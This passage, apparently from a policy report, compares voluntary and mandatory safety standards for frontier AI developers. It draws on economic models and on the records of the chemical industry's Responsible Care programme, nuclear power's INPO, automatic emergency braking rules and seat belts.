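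A legal minimum quality of one-third would stop the collapse. Average quality would be two-thirds and the price 1, enough to keep even the best sellers. The total gain from trade would be 0.22. A minimum of 0.2 would keep only sellers with quality between 0.2 and 0.6, for a gain of 0.08. A minimum of 0.6 would keep the best sellers but exclude many whose services were worth buying, for a gain of 0.16.

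According to Healthcare Economist's summary of the paper, a minimum helps most when buyers care a lot about quality, demand responds little to price, and extra quality is cheap to supply. The last condition looks doubtful for frontier AI. Leland also accepted that alternatives such as certification would probably be better than licensing. Certification lets buyers knowingly choose something cheaper, but it works only if they can understand the certificate.

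Others have questioned how general the result is. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger confirms that a minimum may or may not be desirable. He finds that if better suppliers have less to gain elsewhere, quality need not be too low without regulation, and licensing is not always an improvement. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) describes a model in which standards leave consumers worse off, because the price already reflects the risk of hiring a charlatan, and excluding charlatans reduces competition and raises prices. Neither objection covers harm to third parties.

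### Which firm the law covers

A weak minimum can reduce safety, depending on which firm it applies to. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari use a mathematical model in which one company creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The creator first invests in performance and safety, and the specialist then adds to both. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with performance and safety, and each firm's costs rise with the square of what it adds. Penalties are strict enough that each firm either obeys the law or drops out.

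In the paper's simplest example, the firms split revenue equally. Without a law, each adds 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.5. Now suppose a law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, which is less than the current total. The creator can stop investing in safety because the specialist must then reach 0.4 alone. The creator loses some revenue but saves its entire safety cost, so its profit rises.

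| Legal minimum | Creator's safety work | Safety of the finished product | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4, for the specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.5 for the creator, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

In this example, a minimum that applies only to the specialist lowers safety if it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. With quadratic costs, such a range exists whenever both firms would invest in both performance and safety without a law. The range still exists if the firms can negotiate their revenue shares. A minimum that applies only to the creator does not lower safety this way.

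Setting a suitable legal minimum for both firms doubles safety and raises both firms' profits. Without the law, each firm would like the other to do more, but neither can rely on a promise. The creator knows that the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it had agreed, and the law solves this problem by making the agreement binding.

The model has one firm at each stage, and customers pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds no backfiring and attributes the difference to its more detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. Even if backfiring is rare, its cause is plausible, since a creator may well leave safety work to its customers if the law holds only them responsible. California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models avoid this problem because they apply to the creator.

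### Tests before release and waiting periods

Choi and colleagues model two rival firms deciding whether to deploy a system immediately or test it first. An unsafe system causes one accident, and its owner then withdraws it. They first ask how much a single firm should pay for that accident. Full liability would make the firm too cautious, because it would bear all of the harm but receive only part of the benefit. If a safe system earns the firm 1 and gives consumers benefits worth 2, the firm receives a third of the total benefit, so it should pay for a third of the harm.

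Competition can lead firms to deploy early even when liability is set correctly. Suppose two firms' systems are so similar that both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 50% chance of each. Suppose also that testing always detects the danger and that a firm that deploys first keeps 80% of the market. For a firm that has the market to itself, assume an accident costs 1.2 times the profit from a safe system. The model's formulas then give each firm the following expected profits.

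| | Rival tests first | Rival deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Firm deploys now | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Each firm does better by deploying now, whatever its rival does, so both deploy and earn a profit of 0.20. A law that requires tests before release would raise each firm's profit to 0.25 and prevent the accident. If the first firm to deploy kept only 65% of the market, deploying while the rival tested would earn 0.225, less than the 0.25 each firm earns when both test. A firm would then prefer to test if it expected its rival to do so, and a voluntary standard might be enough. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the advantage of being first, for instance by supporting open-weight models, but expect that direct regulation may still be necessary.

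When tests are poor and the systems are similar, firms may instead wait too long to deploy, because each hopes to learn from the other's accident or success. A law that only makes them wait would not solve that problem. But Choi and colleagues find that if an accident could be catastrophic and the later period matters about as much as the earlier one, society does best when neither firm deploys early.

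Qi compares a test requirement with a compulsory waiting period. In the model, two firms choose when to release a system that steadily improves and becomes safer as they develop it. The first to release wins a larger share of the market. The table uses Qi's illustrative inputs, with a first-mover share of 70%. Quality is a percentage of the highest level the system could reach, and welfare is society's gains minus the harm.

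| Policy | Release time | Quality at release | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 32% | −0.59 |
| Compulsory wait of 0.19 | 0.38 | 17% | −1.14 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 54% | 0.11 |
| Credible voluntary commitments | 2.40 | 91% | 0.70 |
| Best legal minimum for quality | 2.64 | 93% | 0.71 |

The waiting period backfires because a firm has to declare its system finished before the wait begins and cannot improve it afterwards. Firms therefore declare earlier and release a worse system on the same date as before. Under a quality minimum, a firm gains nothing by declaring early.

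Qi notes that a waiting period would improve quality if firms could keep working during it. It could also help if reviewers used it to find and reject dangerous systems. These conditions seem realistic for AI, where a developer can keep fixing problems while evaluators test a model, so the result is mainly a reason to avoid rules that freeze a model during review.

Qi's case for a quality minimum rests on a model in which a better system is always safer. But a more capable frontier AI system can be more dangerous, so a real minimum would have to measure safeguards separately from capability, which is harder.

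### Rules that lag or favour incumbents

A law can also fall behind the technology. Suppose all ten developers comply with a minimum of 12, but new kinds of model halve the protection from the required precautions. The developers still spend 660, while the public gets the equivalent of 60 units. Revising a voluntary standard is usually faster than amending a statute.

Legislators can state general duties and leave the details to technical standards, but this may only move the delay to the standards bodies. Qi points to the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose work on standards for the AI Act has repeatedly run late. Without a precise definition, a requirement may in practice act as a delay rather than a test of quality.

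Regulators often need the industry's help to keep up, and firms may use that influence to shape rules in their own interest, which economists call regulatory capture. Leland found that an industry that sets its own minimum is likely to set it too high, because a high minimum limits the number of sellers. In the example where developers share a profit of 1,000, a minimum of 20 leaves seven firms with 143 each before safety costs. After those costs, the developer with the lowest costs keeps 123 and the next keeps 103, compared with 100 each without the law. Both would gain from supporting the law even if it did nothing for safety.

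A strict rule may still be a good one even if firms support it for this reason. In Qi's model, when there are fewer competitors, each has less reason to hurry, so they release later and at higher quality. But the surviving firms may charge more, and a rule written by incumbents may impose costs on newcomers that have little to do with safety. Legislators can reduce that risk by exempting small firms, though a small developer can then build a dangerous model outside the law.

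### Compulsion or choice

The main argument for a legal minimum is that a voluntary standard is likely to miss the developers that expect to gain most from skimping on safety, because they have the most reason to stay out. A law can assure more careful firms that their rivals face the same costs, and in the examples from Choi and colleagues and from Laufer and colleagues, the firms themselves earn more under such a law.

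Critics can reply that the same developer also has the most to gain from breaking the law, so the assurance is only as reliable as the inspections, and it does not cover rivals abroad. This objection is serious when the firm holds the evidence, but weaker for duties that are easy to check, such as an outside evaluation before each release.

The case for voluntary standards is strongest while nobody knows which precautions work or how strict they should be. Developers can try different approaches, and a badly designed standard burdens only the firms that choose it. In Qi's example, credible voluntary commitments achieve almost the same welfare as the best legal minimum, without a regulator having to work out the right level.

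But those commitments are credible only because others can observe a broken promise and punish it. Qi finds that if a firm can break its promise without consequence, firms release as early as if nobody had promised anything. A law that holds firms to their own promises, as SB 53 does, could provide the penalty. And the industry learns little from trying different approaches if developers keep the results to themselves.

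Legislators can set a legal minimum even if they are unsure of the right level, because they can start low. In Qi's model, any minimum above what the firms would choose on their own, up to the best level, improves welfare, and welfare declines only as the minimum rises past the best level. But in the ten-developer example, if the law ends the reward for a voluntary standard of 12, a legal minimum below 6 leaves total safety lower than before.

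## Voluntary programmes in chemicals, nuclear power and manufacturing

Chemical companies, nuclear operators and manufacturers had voluntary safety and environmental programmes long before AI developers did. Researchers know most about the chemical industry. American plants that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to report their emissions every year since 1987, whether or not their owners joined the industry's programme.

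### Why it is hard to compare members with non-members

The simplest test of a voluntary programme is to compare firms that joined with firms that did not. But firms choose whether to join, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that affect safety.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme has no effect, and that firms with old plants cut their emissions by 2% a year while firms with modern plants cut theirs by 6%. If 80% of members but only 20% of non-members have old plants, members cut emissions by an average of 2.8% a year and non-members by 5.2%, so the programme looks harmful. If the proportions were reversed, it would look effective.

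Researchers can deal with this in several ways. They can match each member with a similar non-member, which removes only measured differences. They can compare the same firm before and after it joins, but this uses only firms whose membership changed. Or they can look for what economists call an instrument, something that makes a firm more likely to join but affects its safety record in no other way. Instruments are hard to find, and no statistical test can prove that one is valid.

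### Responsible Care

Several accidents in the 1980s damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, especially the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except for people who lived near a plant, the public did not distinguish between companies, so a firm could do little for its own reputation by becoming safer alone.

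The chemical industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. It made the programme a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies, which produced most of the industry's output. Nash compared the environmental codes of several American trade associations and found that such codes emerged only in industries that the public and government considered untrustworthy, out of control or inherently unsafe.

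Responsible Care was a process standard. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no level of safety or pollution for a company to reach. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but decided by how much. King and Lenox note that it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

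The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never expelled one. Antitrust law also limits how competitors may punish one another. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A member could neglect this nominally members-only standard almost as safely as an open-access one.

Two kinds of company had particular reason to join. A large chemical company such as Du Pont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it can benefit from improving that reputation even if smaller firms free ride. A company with a poor record can use membership to deflect blame for an accident by saying it followed common practice. Critics also find it harder to single out the worst companies when all members look alike from outside.

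King and Lenox found signs of both motives. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and compared each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those expected of a plant its size in the same line of business. Members were larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals than other firms, and they polluted more than expected.

The evidence that firms joined to deflect criticism of their pollution is the weaker of the two. The correlation between membership and excess pollution is only 0.08, compared with 0.30 between membership and size. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left to protect their reputations.

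### What happened to members' pollution

After 1989, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. The gap was small, about a ninth of the usual variation in firms' yearly improvement. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They found no evidence in any test that the programme made its members improve faster.

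The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members accounted for most of the acceleration in improvement. In one regression, their yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, the standard lowered total pollution mainly through the firms that had not adopted it. But the comparison has only three years of data from before the programme, so it can't show whether non-members would have improved faster anyway.

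Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed self-selection more directly in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their instruments for membership include the characteristics of a company's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has less to lose by joining Responsible Care, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The New Jersey pressure does not directly affect the Louisiana plant, so any resulting change in that plant's emissions would be due to membership, assuming Dow does not carry cleaner methods from one plant to the other.

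In a simple comparison, members' plants emitted about 20% more toxic air pollution per employee than similar non-members' plants. After correcting for which firms chose to join, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the original gap therefore came from the kind of firm that joined rather than from membership itself. The corrected estimates are compatible with anything from a 2% reduction in emissions per employee to a 12% increase, which suggests that any benefit from the programme was small.

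Using a larger sample, the two economists later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with an average fall of about 4% a year across all plants. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither estimate suggests that Responsible Care made its members cleaner. If membership does raise pollution, one possible explanation is that it protects companies from criticism and so weakens their reason to improve.

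### Fewer accidents

The same programme seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, of which there were 304. The first row of the table comes from slides on the study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

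| Comparison | Members' accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| All members with all non-members | 0.47 more |
| Members with similar non-members | 0.66 fewer |
| Members with their estimated record outside the programme, using an instrument | 2.99 fewer |

The programme looks harmful in the raw figures because members had larger and more hazardous plants. The instrument for membership is the share of a company's toxic emissions that fell under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company that already had to cut those emissions could meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost, so it was more likely to join. The equipment that captures air pollutants does little to prevent falls, fires or explosions, so the rules should not have affected accidents directly.

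The largest estimate is a 69% reduction, but it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. It also implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, almost four times the non-members' actual rate. The matched comparison is more credible. It implies a reduction of roughly 30%, worth about $180 million a year in avoided losses, although matching can't account for unmeasured differences.

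Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast with pollution to who bears the cost. An explosion damages the company's own plant and exposes it to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, whereas the law left several of the toxic emissions in the data unregulated. Accidents are also cheaper to prevent, because a company can reduce them through closer attention from managers, while cutting emissions usually requires new equipment. Responsible Care encouraged this attention by making chief executives sign the yearly reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings.

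The programme therefore worked best where firms already had a reason to be careful and mainly needed a reminder. By the same logic, a voluntary AI standard is likely to do more to prevent failures that hurt a developer's own business than to prevent harm to third parties.

### Adding outside auditors

The industry responded to its critics by adding outside checks. In 2002, when Lenox presented further findings, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, the association required every member to have independent auditors certify its management system, with the first audits due by the end of 2007.

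Responsible Care also needed renewing because the law had come to require much of what the programme did. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered 13% of its original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. Some companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme, since members that already followed the codes had no way to stand out. Some critics argue that the industry had hoped to keep legislators away. If so, it largely failed, though the laws might have been stricter without the programme.

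The new rule gave researchers a better test than the original programme had, because it applied to existing members whether or not they wanted audits. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared how emissions changed between 1996 and 2010 at 821 plants, some owned by members and some not, and found no discernible effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect.

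Some members may have prepared for the audits as soon as the association announced them in 2002, which would make the comparison less clear. Serious accidents are also rare, so a modest improvement could go undetected. But the results were more likely disappointing because the auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, and the standard did not say how ambitious those goals had to be.

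### ISO 14001

The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Organisations in any industry may adopt the standard, and outside auditors certify those that meet it. Like Responsible Care, ISO 14001 requires a management system but does not require any particular level of emissions.

The results for ISO 14001 look better. In a 2013 draft review, Vidovic and colleagues single out two studies as the most systematic, Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006). Using different methods, both found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Russo (2009) found that early adopters had lower emissions, and that emissions fell further the longer a facility had been certified.

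King and colleagues (2005) found that certification shows outsiders that a facility is working on its management system, but is not associated with lower emissions. Several early studies reported large benefits, but some used questionnaires, probably answered by the same managers who had chosen to seek certification. One of these surveyed only certified firms and so had no comparison group.

Potoski and Prakash's result suggests that audits discourage firms from adopting a standard and then ignoring it, even when the public never sees the auditors' findings. That would explain why ISO 14001 did better than early Responsible Care, which had no audits, but not why adding audits to Responsible Care made no difference.

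Self-selection may account for part of the gap. Facilities choose whether to seek ISO 14001, and one that already plans to reduce its emissions has more reason to pay for an audit. Responsible Care's members had to accept audits or leave the association, so audits were not limited to the firms keenest to have them. The two kinds of study also cover different industries and years, and some chemical companies may have held ISO 14001 certificates before 2005. Still, the Responsible Care results are probably the better guide to what audits achieve at firms that did not ask for them.

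Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's later summary of the research, concludes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. These checks play a supporting role, since auditors can detect weak performers but somebody still has to penalise them.

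### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Nuclear operators in the United States built a programme with that kind of pressure behind it. After a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the utilities that owned nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A panel appointed by President Carter had recommended this, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

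Like the chemical companies, nuclear plant operators wanted to protect their industry's shared reputation. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of INPO, takes its title from this situation and treats the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

INPO inspects the plants itself, usually with teams of about 20 people. In IBEW Local 97 (2021), a union representative describes a two-week visit in which evaluators followed jobs across the site and identified five strengths and two areas for improvement. The plant already held a grade of 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, INPO announces every plant's grade at a conference of the utilities' chief executives. INPO's board also consists of utility executives, 12 of whom were chief executives when NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* described it. An accident at a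 poorly graded plant would therefore also hurt the companies of the executives who hear its grade.

The mildest sanction is embarrassment in front of peers, and the next is financial. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that a utility must belong to INPO to buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, and that INPO's inspections help determine the premium. Because the insured companies own NEIL, a careless plant costs the other members money.

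INPO's last resort is to go to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can revoke a plant's licence. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees describes a case in which INPO brought about the dismissal of a plant owner's two top executives by giving the NRC damaging information. The Chemical Manufacturers Association could not make a comparable threat.

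Nobody has measured how much INPO reduced the risk of an accident. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no non-members for comparison. The regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit INPO with the regulator's work. The NRC's assessments for 2025 placed five reactors in the second best of five performance categories and all the others in the best. That is a good record, but the operators, INPO, the insurers and the regulator all contributed to it.

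The effect of insurance on its own is also uncertain. The accident happened even though operators already had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, which belonged to a pool of insurance companies rather than to the utilities. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* takes this as a sign that a mutual is better at making firms police one another, but accepts that nobody can tell how many accidents would have happened without the earlier insurer. Its author, who works for a company that insures AI, favours a similar scheme for AI developers.

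INPO had other advantages that few industries share. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reported that only 26 American utilities had nuclear plants, on 66 sites. Government regulation also limited economic competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to one that spent less. Frontier developers are also few, but they compete hard for customers.

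A shared reputation can also give firms a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to reveal poor practices at both companies. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. King and Lenox see a similar weakness in the chemical industry's programme. It aimed to protect the industry's reputation, which an association can do by changing public opinion of the pollution instead of reducing it.

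The regulator may also come to rely too heavily on the industry. In *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, accused the NRC of leaving safety to the operators. It quoted an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency "did not have to buckle to industry pressure". If INPO depends on the threat of regulation, as Rees and others argue, a regulator that defers to the industry weakens INPO as well.

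The presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Bill Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

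## Legal minimums in cars, medicines and shipping

The chemical and nuclear programmes ran alongside government regulation, so it is hard to say how much either achieved alone. Automatic emergency braking in American cars is easier to interpret because a voluntary standard came first. Car makers covering almost the whole market signed it, and eight years later the regulator issued a much stricter compulsory standard.

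### The braking commitment of 2016

An automatic emergency braking system uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In September 2015, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, challenged the industry to make these systems standard. According to NHTSA, ten makers had joined by the first announcement that month, and ten more followed in March 2016. The 20 makers represented more than 99% of the American market (NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers*, 2016).

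The commitment covered cars and trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds from September 2022, and those up to 10,000 pounds from September 2025. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that each maker had to fit the brakes to at least 95% of the vehicles it produced. The system had to slow the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. It did not have to prevent the collision or recognise pedestrians. Makers reported their own figures and vouched for their own systems, and the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports helped to monitor progress.

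The annual reports from IIHS, beginning with *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019), show how adoption spread.

| Production year ending in August | Makers that had met the 95% target |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 |
| 2019 | 4 |
| 2020 | 10 |
| 2021 | 12 |
| 2022 | 15 |
| 2023 | 20 |

Individual makers differed widely from the average. In 2020, half of them had already met the target, but five still fitted the brakes to fewer than half of their vehicles (IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*, 2020). Stellantis, which owns Chrysler and Jeep, went from 43% in 2021 to 96% in 2022 (IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal*, 2022). General Motors, Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover each rose from 75% or less to at least 96% in the final year. The common deadline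 seems to have influenced makers, even though they faced no fine for missing it.

Carmakers had several of the usual reasons to adopt a voluntary standard. The technology already existed and the tests were undemanding. Nearly every rival had signed, so the cost put no maker at much of a disadvantage. Buyers could see a benefit, since the brakes protected them and their cars. IIHS and Consumer Reports gave credit for good systems in their ratings, and NHTSA planned to include the brakes in its own star ratings from the 2018 model year. Insurers hoped to offer discounts.

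The 95% target applied to a maker's total production, so a maker could meet it while neglecting a small class of vehicles. By 2023, General Motors had reached the 2025 target for its whole range but had fitted the brakes to only 6% of its vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds. Ford had fitted them to 78% of its vehicles in that class, and Mercedes-Benz and Nissan to all of theirs.

### How many crashes the commitment prevented

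In 2016, NHTSA estimated that the commitment would make automatic emergency braking standard three years sooner than formal regulation could. IIHS expected it to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries in those three years. By the end of 2023, IIHS estimated that it would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. These projections rely on IIHS's finding that warning and braking systems together halve rear-end crashes.

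Later evidence supports that finding. MITRE, a non-profit that runs a data-sharing partnership between car makers and NHTSA, linked vehicles from the 2015 to 2023 model years to police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states (MITRE, 2025). Vehicles with automatic emergency brakes had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction grew from 46% in the 2015–2017 models to 52% in the 2021–2023 models, so makers kept improving their systems although the standard stayed the same.

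It is harder to tell how many cars would have had the brakes without the commitment. Mercedes-Benz and Tesla met the target four years early, and may well have planned to before they signed. The commitment probably had more effect on the makers that rushed to catch up at the end.

NHTSA's claim that a rule would have taken longer is plausible. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, a column in a truckers' magazine, cites a congressional report that NHTSA had completed only 38 of the 57 rules Congress ordered in its transport laws of 2012, 2015 and 2021. According to the column, such delays sometimes prevent bad rules. But the commitment may have reduced the pressure for a law, so the three years may overstate its advantage.

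### What the 2024 rule added

Congress ordered NHTSA in 2021 to set a minimum performance standard for automatic emergency braking. The agency issued it in May 2024 as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*.

| | 2016 commitment | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 95% of each maker's light vehicles | Every new light vehicle up to 10,000 pounds |
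| Vehicle ahead | Slow down by 5 or 10 mph in tests at 12 and 25 mph | Avoid contact in tests at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid contact in tests, in daylight and darkness |
| Main deadline | September 2022 | September 2029 |
| If a vehicle falls short | The maker misses its public target | The maker cannot legally sell it |

The rule also prohibits a switch whose only purpose is to turn the brakes off, with an exception for law enforcement, and requires a warning when the system malfunctions. Vehicles must pass tests that check whether they brake when nothing is in the way.

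About 90% of new light vehicles already had some form of automatic emergency braking in 2022, so the rule mainly sets a stricter standard rather than extending the technology to more vehicles. NHTSA argued that most deaths, injuries and property damage occur above 25 mph, beyond the speeds tested under the commitment. Of the 1,798 fatal rear-end crashes in 2019 in which a light vehicle struck another, only 16 happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less. A system that passes a low-speed test may still help at higher speeds, but the commitment did not ensure that it would.

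Star ratings had only partly closed the gap. About 65% of new vehicles met the more demanding tests in NHTSA's ratings programme. Two earlier technologies, stability control and rear visibility systems, had reached about 70% of vehicles while the programme promoted them.

NHTSA expected ratings to work less predictably for pedestrian braking, because it protects people outside the car. This externality makes firms undersupply safety. The technology is also less mature. In MITRE's study, pedestrian braking reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%.

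NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. About $282 million was for software on every vehicle, and the rest was for an extra radar sensor on the 5% of vehicles that needed one. NHTSA valued the benefits at between $6.2 billion and $7.6 billion, depending on the discount rate. If its estimate of lives saved is right, costs would have to be at least 17 times its estimate to outweigh the benefits.

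The rule applies equally to foreign and American firms because it covers vehicles made for sale in the United States, wherever they are built. Car makers that sell around the world would rather meet one standard. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), the trade group for most large car makers, complained that the rule conflicted with other countries' rules, and car makers asked NHTSA to adopt the European standard instead, according to Fox Business' *Automakers call for 'practically impossible' automatic emergency braking rule to be reconsidered*.

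### The industry's challenge

The auto industry had met the voluntary braking standard but opposed making one mandatory. In June 2024, the Alliance asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, calling it practically impossible to meet with available technology. Vehicle Service Pros' *Alliance for Automotive Innovation asks NHTSA, Congress to reconsider automatic braking rule* (2024) reports the group's complaint that only one tested vehicle had passed. The group also said that NHTSA had greatly underestimated the cost and that the brakes would behave erratically and frustrate drivers.

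The last objection has merit, because a system that brakes more readily may also brake when it should not. Truck drivers have reported false activations caused by overpass shadows, and NHTSA has been investigating unexpected braking in some Freightliner trucks since 2023. A truck that stops suddenly in a traffic lane is a hazard. The rule for light vehicles includes false-activation tests for this reason, though a few tests cannot cover every road condition.

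In November 2024, NHTSA accepted parts of the petitions. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes the resulting rule as largely unchanged. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule, and the case is still pending.

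On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031 (NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). It said the technology had progressed less than expected. Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that the systems still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal is not final, and the agency is asking for evidence on false braking and on whether carmakers can meet the rule.

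Two years earlier, NHTSA had called the technology mature and reported that many 2019 and 2020 models avoided collisions in tests at higher speeds than its ratings required. The agency may have been too optimistic. Carmakers may also have had less reason to invest once a court case and a new administration made a delay likely.

A ban on sales is so severe that a regulator may change the deadline rather than impose the ban on much of the market. NHTSA feared that makers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which would then be illegal to sell, according to the notice quoted by Land Line. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, raised the same possibility in a Reuters report, which Boursorama published in translation as *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

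Safety campaigners called the delay unnecessary in a statement reproduced in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). If NHTSA's 2024 estimate is right and no maker would comply before 2031 unless required to, two more years would lead to about 724 more deaths. The true figure is probably lower, because NHTSA expected many models to meet the rule early as makers redesigned them. It would be lower still if the original deadline was impossible to meet.

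Industry pressure has also slowed voluntary tools. NHTSA delayed tougher criteria for its star ratings by a year after the Alliance objected to the timetable, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*. Nearly every new car now has the low-speed brakes, but no one has to comply with the stricter rule yet.

### Seat belts

Seat belts show that few companies may adopt a voluntary standard at first, even when almost any of them could. Volvo began fitting the three-point belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin in 1959, and let other carmakers use the patent for free. American carmakers mostly sold simpler lap belts as optional extras until several states began to require belts in the early 1960s.

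Federal rules required lap belts in new cars from 1968, with shoulder belts in the front outer seats. The two could be separate straps until the 1974 model year, when makers had to combine them into a three-point belt in those seats. Volvo had offered everyone that design about 14 years earlier. The rules also covered imported cars, so foreign makers had to comply to sell in the United States.

Seat belts protect only drivers who fasten them, and in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven did. For 1974 models, regulators had tried requiring an interlock that prevented the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers disliked it so much that Congress prohibited the requirement the same year. This is a clear precedent for the opposition to unpredictable automatic brakes.

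Laws requiring people to wear seat belts worked better. The Australian state of Victoria passed the first in 1970, and New York was the first American state to follow, in 1984. Every other state except New Hampshire eventually required adults to wear belts too, and about nine in ten Americans in front seats now do. The belts were cheap, so much of the difficulty with these laws lay in enforcing them and in drivers' objections to being told what to do.

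### Do drivers undo safety rules?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared actual road deaths with what earlier trends predicted and argued that car safety rules had saved no lives overall. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices the law required. Peltzman suggested that drivers who felt safer took more risks. Some of his data showed fewer deaths among people in cars, offset by more deaths among pedestrians.

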